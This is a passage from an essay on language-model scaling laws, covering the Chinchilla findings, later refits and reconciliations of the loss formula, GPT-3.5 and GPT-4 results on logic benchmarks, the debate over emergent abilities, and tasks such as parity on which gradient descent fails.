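OpenAI's GPT-3 followed within months. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* points out that it had 175 billion parameters, while the largest model behind the scaling laws had 1.5 billion. OpenAI reported that GPT-3's loss stayed close to the trend for compute. This was a strong test of whether larger models would keep improving, but it did little to test the advice to put most new compute into parameters. That would have required comparing GPT-3 with a second model trained with the same compute, fewer parameters and more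 text.

Other developers followed the advice without running that comparison. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and, like GPT-3, was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

### How Chinchilla reversed the advice

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

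"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) trained models of a range of sizes, each for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it identified the run that had reached the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

They also fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes, each using a full budget, so larger models trained on fewer tokens. For each budget, a plot of final loss against model size had a clear lowest point. Models to the left of it were too small, and models to the right had trained on too few tokens. The curve compares separately trained models, so its valley is unrelated to valleys in the loss landscape. Across the budgets, the model size at the lowest point grew as compute to the power 0.49.

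The third method fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs and gave an exponent of 0.46. All three estimates are far below 0.73. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

These estimates suggested a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters for the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and named it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also needed much less compute to run than Gopher because it had a quarter as many parameters.

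Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser and stored its parameters more precisely during training, which complicates the comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues found that these changes alone improved a smaller model. In a more controlled test, they trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 4.7 billion parameters, near the size that Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended. The other had 2.8 billion, near the size that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and it ended with the lower loss.

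### The loss formula for Chinchilla and Gopher

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has become the standard way to describe the loss of a language model:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares model size to the aperture of a telescope and training length to the exposure time. Increasing either reveals finer detail, and an astronomer can partly make up for a lack of one with more of the other.

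The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, they give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

and for Gopher, with N = 280 billion and D = 300 billion,

L = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.03 relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.09, a net difference of 0.06. Most of each model's total loss is E, which no model can remove. Measured above E, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about a fifth lower than Gopher's, so the difference is more substantial than 0.06 looks next to Chinchilla's gain of almost eight points on MMLU.

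The best split for any budget follows from the same formula. Because C ≈ 6ND, adding 10% to either the parameters or the tokens adds 10% to the cost. A budget is therefore well spent when a small percentage increase in either would lower the loss by the same amount. Setting αA/N^α equal to βB/D^β and substituting D = C/6N gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is exactly 0.5 and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every compute budget. For Chinchilla, that ratio was 20.

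### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually reduce the learning rate gradually during training, and the loss falls further as the steps become smaller. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for all their models and included losses from partway through training, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than they would have been in runs meant to end at that point. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made short runs look worse than they should have and contributed to the conclusion that models should grow faster than their data.

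Two later studies found that this explanation accounts for little of the gap. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the difference to how each group counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Pearce and Song estimate that the table makes up about half of a model with 10 million other parameters, but under 4% of one with 1.5 billion. As models grow, the count without embeddings therefore rises faster than the true total, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does.

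To check this, Pearce and Song removed embeddings from the parameter count in the Chinchilla formula and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used. The exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on the constants they used. They also trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs both ways, which gave 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without. Changing from Kaplan and colleagues' type of learning-rate schedule to Hoffmann and colleagues' raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann and colleagues had reported the lower exponent.

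Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, started by reproducing Kaplan and colleagues' result on two datasets. They then removed the discrepancy by accounting for the compute spent in the last layer, correcting the length of the warmup, and adjusting the optimiser settings for model size. They too found that careful learning-rate decay was not essential.

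Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens in all. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters should stop training after one billion tokens, before that warmup has finished.

The two studies weight the causes of the discrepancy somewhat differently, but both found that the accounting mattered much more than the decay schedule. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also reproduced the discrepancy by changing whether they counted the embeddings.

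### How refits changed the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula had a problem of its own. At Chinchilla's scale, the published constants call for about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, used about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours from a chart in the original paper. They then fitted the same formula again and obtained

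L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Fitting five constants is an optimisation problem. Hoffmann and colleagues guarded against local minima by running the fit from a grid of starting values, but they did not notice that their software was stopping too early. It averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, and the average was small enough to trigger the stopping rule. The same mistake produced a range for the exponent of only 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper made the fit even worse.

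The new constants give a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 ≈ 2.00 for Gopher. They also support the balance DeepMind chose between Chinchilla's parameters and training tokens, since 10% more parameters would lower the predicted loss by 0.0027 and 10% more tokens would lower it by 0.0026. For Gopher, the reductions are 0.0016 and 0.0045, so 10% more tokens would have helped nearly three times as much as 10% more parameters.

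The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it nearly optimal on a different dataset, the Pile. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' charts and got an exponent of about 0.50. But DeepSeek found that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text.

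*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio also applies only to getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer with millions of users will often train a smaller model for much longer because it costs less to run. Alibaba, for example, trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,500 tokens per parameter.

At such extremes the formula itself becomes less accurate. Because it adds separate terms for parameters and data, it implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two interact, and that increasing both lowers the loss by more than the separate terms predict. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k, which they also fitted:

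L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On one set of training runs, the extra constant cut the average error in predicting the loss of much larger models from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on another the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The choice of formula affects the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters more than it affects the predicted loss. At the largest current budgets, the two recommended ratios differ by a factor of about 100.

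### Where getting stuck would hide

None of these formulas has a separate term for training getting stuck. Hoffmann and colleagues derived theirs by dividing the loss into the loss of an ideal predictor, the extra loss of the best possible network with N parameters, and the gap between that network and the trained one. A local minimum would add to this gap. But they assumed the gap depends only on the amount of data, D, and represented it as B/D^β, which shrinks to zero as D grows. This term therefore cannot represent a shortfall that would remain however long training continued.

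Such a shortfall would end up in the other constants. If every run finished 0.05 above the lowest loss its network could reach, regardless of network size or amount of text, the fitted value of E would be 0.05 too high and the curve would look just as smooth. If the shortfall shrank as networks grew, it would be absorbed into A/N^α instead.

An independent measurement of the entropy of text, which is the loss of an ideal predictor, would reveal an error in E, but nobody has one that is accurate enough. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same experiments, the estimate of E changed by 0.12, more than twice the imagined shortfall.

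Researchers also select the runs that go into these curves. Barkeshli and colleagues define L(N, D) as the lowest loss over all the learning rates, batch sizes and other settings they try. Taking the lowest loss removes occasional failures, such as the ones at Baidu, but leaves any failure that affects every run, and such a failure may not be visible in the curve. Kaplan and colleagues' plot of the best model size against compute was very close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, yet according to Porian and colleagues, part of its slope came from poor training settings.

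When Kaplan and colleagues changed only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters, they estimated that the final loss varied by about 0.02. If the loss landscape were full of valleys with very different depths, training from different starting points should give more varied results. Ordinary runs are therefore unlikely to get stuck at random, though they could all stop at a similar height above the global minimum.

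The smooth curves show that any shortfall in the solutions gradient descent finds is regular, but they don't show that it is zero. This hardly matters for extending the curve, because a regular shortfall is already part of the trend, but it matters a good deal for estimating how much a better training method could lower the loss.

### Why the curve is a power law

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of their scaling laws. Theorists have since offered several, and most start from properties of the data.

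Language is full of power laws. For example, a few words are very common and a great many are rare. Suppose a model has to learn a long list of separate facts, and the kth fact comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k². After learning the 10 most common facts, the model still makes errors on the rest, whose frequencies add up to about 0.095 times that of the most common fact. After 100 facts, the remainder is about 0.010. Each tenfold increase in the number of facts learned cuts the remaining errors by a factor of roughly ten, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. If the frequencies fell off more slowly, as 1/k^1.1, the same increase would cut the errors by only about a fifth. Barkeshli and colleagues list several theories of this kind, along with proofs that power laws in the data lead to power laws in the loss for simpler models.

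A different idea relates the exponent to the number of features that matter in the data. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes twice as many examples along a line, but 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many in a space with ten dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the exponent might be very roughly one divided by the number of relevant features. For their data exponent of 0.095, that would be about ten features, which seems strangely few for all of written English.

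*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* proposes that the cause lies in the network itself, with one part of the loss falling in inverse proportion to the width of the layers and another in inverse proportion to their number. If a transformer keeps the same proportions as it grows, its number of parameters, N, rises as the cube of the width. Both parts of the loss would then fall as N^(−1/3), close to the fitted exponents of 0.34 and 0.35.

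Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data needs to contain a power law. They generated a random graph of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, in which every pair of points had the same chance of being linked. Each "text" was a random walk, a sequence of points made by following randomly chosen links. No point was much more common than the others, and neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law.

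They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the results better than an exponential curve, with an average squared error about 7 times smaller when they varied the parameters and 24 times smaller when they varied the data.

This refutes the claim that scaling laws require power laws in the data. The result is weaker evidence about language. Even a program that counted how often one point follows another would have an excess loss that falls as 1/D, so we should expect some kind of power law in the amount of data. The exponents were also much larger than those for language. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained on progressively simpler imitations of English, the exponent for parameters changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the exponent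 for data stayed near 0.5. The blog post *scaling laws* describes work by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) that predicts the data exponent from statistics of the text. I think the most likely reading is that power laws arise easily when a network learns many things, and that the structure of the data affects how steep they are.

### Low loss and particular tasks

Scaling laws predict the average loss on text like the training text. They assume that the text is new to the model, since repeated text has its own scaling laws. The loss on other kinds of writing usually follows a similar trend. When Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia, the loss on these fell in parallel with the loss on web pages, but stayed higher by a nearly constant amount.

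Performance on a given task is much harder to infer from the loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a multiplication problem, and that a model raises the probability it gives to the right digit from 0.1 to 0.99. The model has gone from guessing to almost always getting the digit right, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0002. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, writing that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

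A model with a lower loss can still be no better, or worse, at some skills. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tests, it beat Gopher by an average of more than ten points across 62 tasks but did worse on four, including mathematical induction and judging logical arguments.

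## 2022 to 2023: logical reasoning from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

By 2022 developers could predict a large model's loss fairly well, but they knew much less about how a lower loss would affect reasoning. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Outsiders could test both models on the same questions.

Most of the debate about these models concerns deduction. A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are true. Someone who accepts the premises can therefore check the answer without knowing anything else about the subject.

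### Scores on exams and benchmarks

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores for both models on more than 30 exams and seven benchmarks. These are five of them:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT, the US law school entrance test (120 to 180 points) | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers (out of 400) | 213, about 10th percentile | 298, about 90th percentile |
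| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics word problems | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval, short programming problems in Python | 48.1% | 67.0% |

The GSM8K scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are not a fair comparison. OpenAI included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data. It also reports using chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, only for GPT-4. OpenAI advised readers to treat GPT-4's 92% as between a normal test result and the result of training for the test.

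The gains were uneven. GPT-4 went from the lowest grade to the second highest on the AP Calculus BC exam, but its grades on two AP English exams and its GRE essay score were the same as GPT-3.5's. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, GPT-4 got 5 of 25 questions right, the result expected from guessing among five options, and GPT-3.5 did slightly better. On the AMC 12, a similar contest for older pupils, GPT-4 scored twice as many points as GPT-3.5.

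### Predicting GPT-4 from much smaller runs

A run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to know in advance how it would turn out. It trained small models with the same methods and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. None of the runs behind the fit used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict its final loss on a collection of the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

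OpenAI also predicted part of the HumanEval score. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program, and for a group of problems OpenAI fitted

−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

As a made-up example, suppose a small model passes 14% of the time on every problem in a group, so the left side is about 2. If using a thousand times as much compute divides this by four, to 0.5, the pass rate rises to 61%. A regular curve can therefore describe a model that goes from usually failing to usually succeeding.

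OpenAI recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate, and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI published no such forecast for the LSAT or any other test of logic.

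### Tests of logic

*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) tested the two models within weeks of GPT-4's release. It used three existing datasets. LogiQA has multiple-choice questions from the Chinese civil service exam, translated into English, and ReClor has reading questions from law and business school entrance tests. AR-LSAT has the LSAT's "logic games", in which test takers order people or objects, or sort them into groups, under a list of rules. Liu and colleagues also assembled a new set of civil service questions written by experts from 2022 onwards, after the September 2021 date at which GPT-4's pretraining data mostly ends.

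| Test | Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 1,572 | 52.4% | 72.3% | 86% |
| LogiQA 2.0, new questions | 1,354 | 38.4% | 58.5% | 83% |
| ReClor | 500 | 57.4% | 87.2% | 63% |
| AR-LSAT | 230 | 20.4% | 33.5% | 56% |
| MED | 5,382 | 55.0% | 89.4% | 91% |
| HELP | 35,891 | 42.1% | 46.0% | 81% |

Both models scored about 14 points lower on the new civil service questions than on the old ones, while people scored only three points lower. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the models struggle with unfamiliar material, and part of the models' scores on the older questions may come from having seen similar ones. But GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 20 points on both sets. If memorised questions had produced that lead, it should have shrunk on the new set.

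The logic games were much harder. Each question has five options, so GPT-3.5's 20% is what random guessing would give, and GPT-4 did not score much higher.

Another weakness of the exam questions in LogiQA and ReClor is that the answers often depend partly on common sense, as *DivLogicEval* (2025) points out, so a higher score could come from knowing more about the world rather than reasoning better. MED and HELP are closer to formal deduction because their questions were generated from logical rules about when a statement can be made narrower or broader. For example, "every dog barked" implies "every small dog barked", whereas "some small dog barked" implies "some dog barked" but not the reverse. World knowledge helps little here because the answers depend on words like "every" and "some".

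On MED, GPT-4 came close to the human average, while GPT-3.5 was far below it. On HELP, which covers the same kind of inference, GPT-4 gained only four points. The answer format may partly explain the small gain, as Liu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 did not reliably give one of the labels they asked for. On another inference test, GPT-4 scored two points lower than GPT-3.5.

### Objections to the scores

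In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) accepted that GPT-4 was a very substantial improvement on GPT-3.5 but concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning". He gave it 21 simple problems. He invented most of them and altered the rest to make them harder to recognise. One of the altered problems was Wason's selection task. In its usual form, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the question is which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, though many people choose A and 4.

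GPT-4 solved none of the 21 problems. Its explanations troubled Arkoudas more than its wrong answers, because they contained mistakes that he thought nobody who understood logical implication would make. Multiple-choice tests cannot reveal such mistakes, since a model can pick the right option for a bad reason.

Failing all 21 problems is strong evidence that GPT-4 could solve few problems of this kind, because a model that could solve a fifth of such problems would fail all 21 less than 1% of the time. But Arkoudas chose the problems himself, so they don't measure how often GPT-4 fails at reasoning in general. A score of zero also doesn't show whether it was better than its predecessor. "Utterly incapable" is hard to reconcile with 89% on MED, while "unreliable" would fit both results. Arkoudas thought it implausible that a language model would match a well-trained engineer, but he did not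 claim that no language model could ever reason. He said that only tests of particular systems could settle the question.

He also distrusted exam scores because the questions might have been in the models' training data. OpenAI had checked for this by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. By this measure, GPT-4's training data contained 39% of the LSAT questions, 25% of the HumanEval problems and none of the bar exam. Leaving out the matching problems lowered its HumanEval score from 67.0% to 65.6%. On the LSAT, it got 84% of the unmatched questions right and 64% of the matched ones, the reverse of what memorisation would produce. Arkoudas objected that such a search misses questions that are worded differently in the training data. He was right, so the civil service questions from 2022 are better evidence than OpenAI's check.

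The bar exam caused a separate dispute. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) tested a GPT-3.5 model on the multiple-choice part, which makes up half of the total score. The model got 50.3% right, twice the guessing rate, and the paper predicted that a language model would soon pass this part. Three months later, GPT-4 got about 76%.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted GPT-4's multiple-choice score. His own 50 runs gave 75.6%, almost exactly what the original testers had found. He disputed GPT-4's placement in the 90th percentile. That figure matches a chart from a February exam in Illinois, and most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4's score of 298 was at about the 68th percentile. He estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile among people taking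 the exam for the first time and the 45th among those who passed. He also questioned the essay marks, because the graders had used no official marking scheme and reported no training in grading bar exams. The original testers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

Martínez seems right about the percentile, but it matters little for comparing the two models. He put GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so GPT-4 still moved up by 60 percentile points. He also tested different prompts. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare instruction to answer the question, and 79.5% with worked examples and a detailed prompt. Differences of a few points between studies may therefore come more from the wording of the prompt than from the model.

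### What changed besides size

It is unclear whether all of this came from scale, because OpenAI changed several things at once and disclosed few of them. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. It did say that GPT-4 was a transformer that could also take images as input, and that its training text came from public and licensed sources. After pretraining, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide further training.

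This later training does not explain the exam results. OpenAI also gave the multiple-choice exams to GPT-4's base model, which averaged 73.7%, compared with 74.0% for the finished model. The finished model did better on the LSAT questions, scoring 72% against the base model's 67%.

The data is a more likely cause. OpenAI added mathematics problems to GPT-4's pretraining text to improve its mathematical reasoning, though these problems were a tiny fraction of the text. Code may also help a model learn to work in steps. But OpenAI's documentation described the GPT-3.5 models as trained on a mixture of text and code, so any difference from GPT-4 would be in the amount of code.

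The only information on GPT-4's size and architecture came from outside reports. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion were active for each token, and that OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, those figures would give about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. OpenAI did not confirm the figures at the time, and it had not published the compute for GPT-3.5 either. The log-perplexities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not published until 2026.

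The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence about scale alone. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's performance are better evidence. OpenAI based them on small models trained with the same methods as GPT-4, so compute was the main difference, and the pass rate on programming problems rose about as much as forecast.

### Problems with many steps

Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems (0.8¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 60%.

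This improvement barely lowers the average loss if few tokens belong to reasoning steps, as with the digits of a multiplication answer. The exam results, however, suggest that the model has learned to reason.

Taking logarithms removes the effect, because the logarithm of the overall success rate is the sum of the logarithms of the success rates for the ten steps. This is probably part of why OpenAI could fit a smooth curve to the logarithm of the pass rate.

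By the same arithmetic, accuracy should fall quickly as problems get longer. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, examined this with long multiplication, logic puzzles and a task that requires combining the answers to many smaller problems. It derived conditions under which errors accumulate as the number of steps grows, whether the steps run in sequence or in parallel. It found limits even in transformers trained on these tasks with every intermediate step written out.

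*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) measured the decline on 1,000 logic grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, drink, hobby and so on, and clues such as "The musician drinks tea" determine who lives where. With N houses and M attributes there are (N!)^M possible arrangements, which is 1,296 for three houses and four attributes and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six of each. A program generated the puzzles and checked that each had exactly one solution, so common sense doesn't help and the models are unlikely to have seen the answers.

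They did not test GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4. The table gives the share of puzzles that some later models solved completely. GPT-4o is OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are "reasoning models", which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering.

| Model | Under 10³ arrangements | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ | All puzzles |
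|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.8% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |

The three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, come from one family, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The larger models solved many more of the small puzzles, but all three solved almost none of the harder ones. Lin and colleagues concluded that increasing model size alone cannot overcome the "curse of complexity", and that models need longer reasoning instead.

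A simpler explanation for the collapse on large puzzles may be a small, constant error rate per step. Suppose the first three groups take 5, 36 and 100 steps, numbers invented to fit the results of Llama-3.1-405B. A model with 96% accuracy per step would then solve 82%, 23% and 2% of them, close to Llama's scores. With 99.8% accuracy per step, it would solve 99%, 93% and 82%, not far from o1's scores. Also, the two larger Llama models each solved only 3 out of 200 puzzles in the third group, too few to detect an improvement between them.

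GPT-4o solved 32% of the puzzles in a single try. When Lin and colleagues let it try each puzzle 128 times, at least one attempt was right for 69% of them. The model could often find the solution, but not reliably. Taking the most common answers across the attempts raised its score to only 38%.

The reasoning models wrote much more. An early version of o1 produced about 5,300 tokens of reasoning per puzzle, compared with 540 for GPT-4o, and it wrote more on harder puzzles until it reached a limit. The scores for o1 are slightly inflated because Lin and colleagues took the best of three runs. Both reasoning models are also about two years old, so their failures on the largest grids are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

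### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper lists tasks on which models did no better than guessing until training compute reached a certain level, then improved quickly. If many abilities behave like this, knowing the next model's loss is not enough to predict what it will be able to do.

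In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Most of the examples used all-or-nothing scoring, in which an answer with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic answers, the sudden jumps turned into gradual improvement.

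The ten-step example shows why both papers can be right about the same data. The accuracy of each step improves gradually, so a researcher who measures it can anticipate the improvement. But a model that makes one mistake in five steps is of little use to someone who needs a correct answer, while one that makes one in twenty is very useful, so the jump is real for that person even though it is predictable in principle.

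Some trends even reverse, which partial credit alone would not explain. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision when the outcome was misleading, such as when someone took a foolish bet and won. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 did well.

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. They trained models of several sizes on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same loss had similar scores, whether they had reached it with more parameters or more tokens. On several tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below about 2.2, and then rose. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with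 smoother measures, so Schaeffer's explanation is incomplete on these tests. The threshold may exist because gradient descent has trouble learning some kinds of reasoning until a model has learned the simpler skills they depend on.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and their tokens, so it cannot be applied to GPT-4. Average loss also does not fully predict task scores when the training text varies. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 tasks with models of up to 12 billion parameters, trained on many different datasets. Scores rose steadily with scale on some tasks, levelled off on others, and fell on a few. The usual method fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy, and its predictions were off by an average of 3.6 percentage points even when it was given the correct future loss. A small neural network cut the error to 2.0 points without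 the future loss, using the model's earlier scores and its probabilities for individual tokens. Two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different tokens, and only some of those tokens matter for a given task.

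## 2017 to 2026: tasks on which gradient descent settles for a poor solution

The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found may mean that gradient descent cannot learn certain skills directly. Researchers have looked for such failures by training networks on small tasks with a known answer, which the networks can represent. On several of these tasks, training doesn't find it, even with practically unlimited examples.

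### Parity and the missing slope

Suppose someone secretly picks 10 of 20 positions. Each training example is a row of 20 random bits, and its label is 1 if the bits in the hidden positions have an odd sum and 0 otherwise. There are 184,756 possible sets of 10 positions. A conventional program can easily find the right one from a few dozen examples, because each example is an equation in binary arithmetic and the program can solve them by Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations.

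Gradient descent needs partly right answers to score better than entirely wrong ones, but in this task they score the same. A guess with nine correct positions and one wrong one gives the true label only when the bit it wrongly includes equals the bit it leaves out, which happens exactly half the time. A guess with no correct positions is also right half the time.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient. Let h(x) be the label of example x, written as +1 or −1, and let g(x) be how much the network's output changes when one parameter changes slightly. Under squared loss, the only part of that parameter's slope that depends on the hidden positions is the average of h(x)g(x). The labelling rules for different sets of positions are uncorrelated with one another. For M such rules, the squares of these averages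 add up to at most the average of g(x)², which gives

typical signal ≤ (typical size of g) / √M

With M = 184,756, the signal is at most about 1/430 of the size of g. If each training step uses 1,000 examples, the random error in the slope is about 1/32 of the size of g, which is about 14 times the signal. With 25 hidden positions out of 50, the signal is less than one 11-millionth of the size of g.

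The bound holds for any network design, so a wider or deeper network does not avoid the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested it on networks with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent every possible parity rule. With about 30 input bits, the networks still did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training. They attributed the failure to uninformative gradients and saw no sign that local minima or saddle points were to blame, though the loss curve would be flat in either case.

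This is strong evidence that gradient descent cannot learn parity, but not proof, because the formal argument assumes a tiny error in every gradient. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, pointed out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the hidden positions from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

### Plateaus that hide progress

Parity is easier when few positions matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network, including small transformers, on the parity of two, three or four hidden positions among 10, 20 or 30. For nearly every combination of settings, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps with at least one of four learning rates. The loss usually stayed flat for most of the run and then dropped suddenly.

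Barak and colleagues' analysis attributes the sudden drop after a long flat loss to gradual progress. From the beginning, the gradient is slightly different for the hidden positions than for the others, and many steps amplify the difference. In a simplified network that they could analyse fully, the error stays at 49% or more for almost all of training, even though the parameters are steadily improving. The experiments also give evidence against a lucky guess in a long random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, but in a million runs none succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting parameters and much less on which examples the network received.

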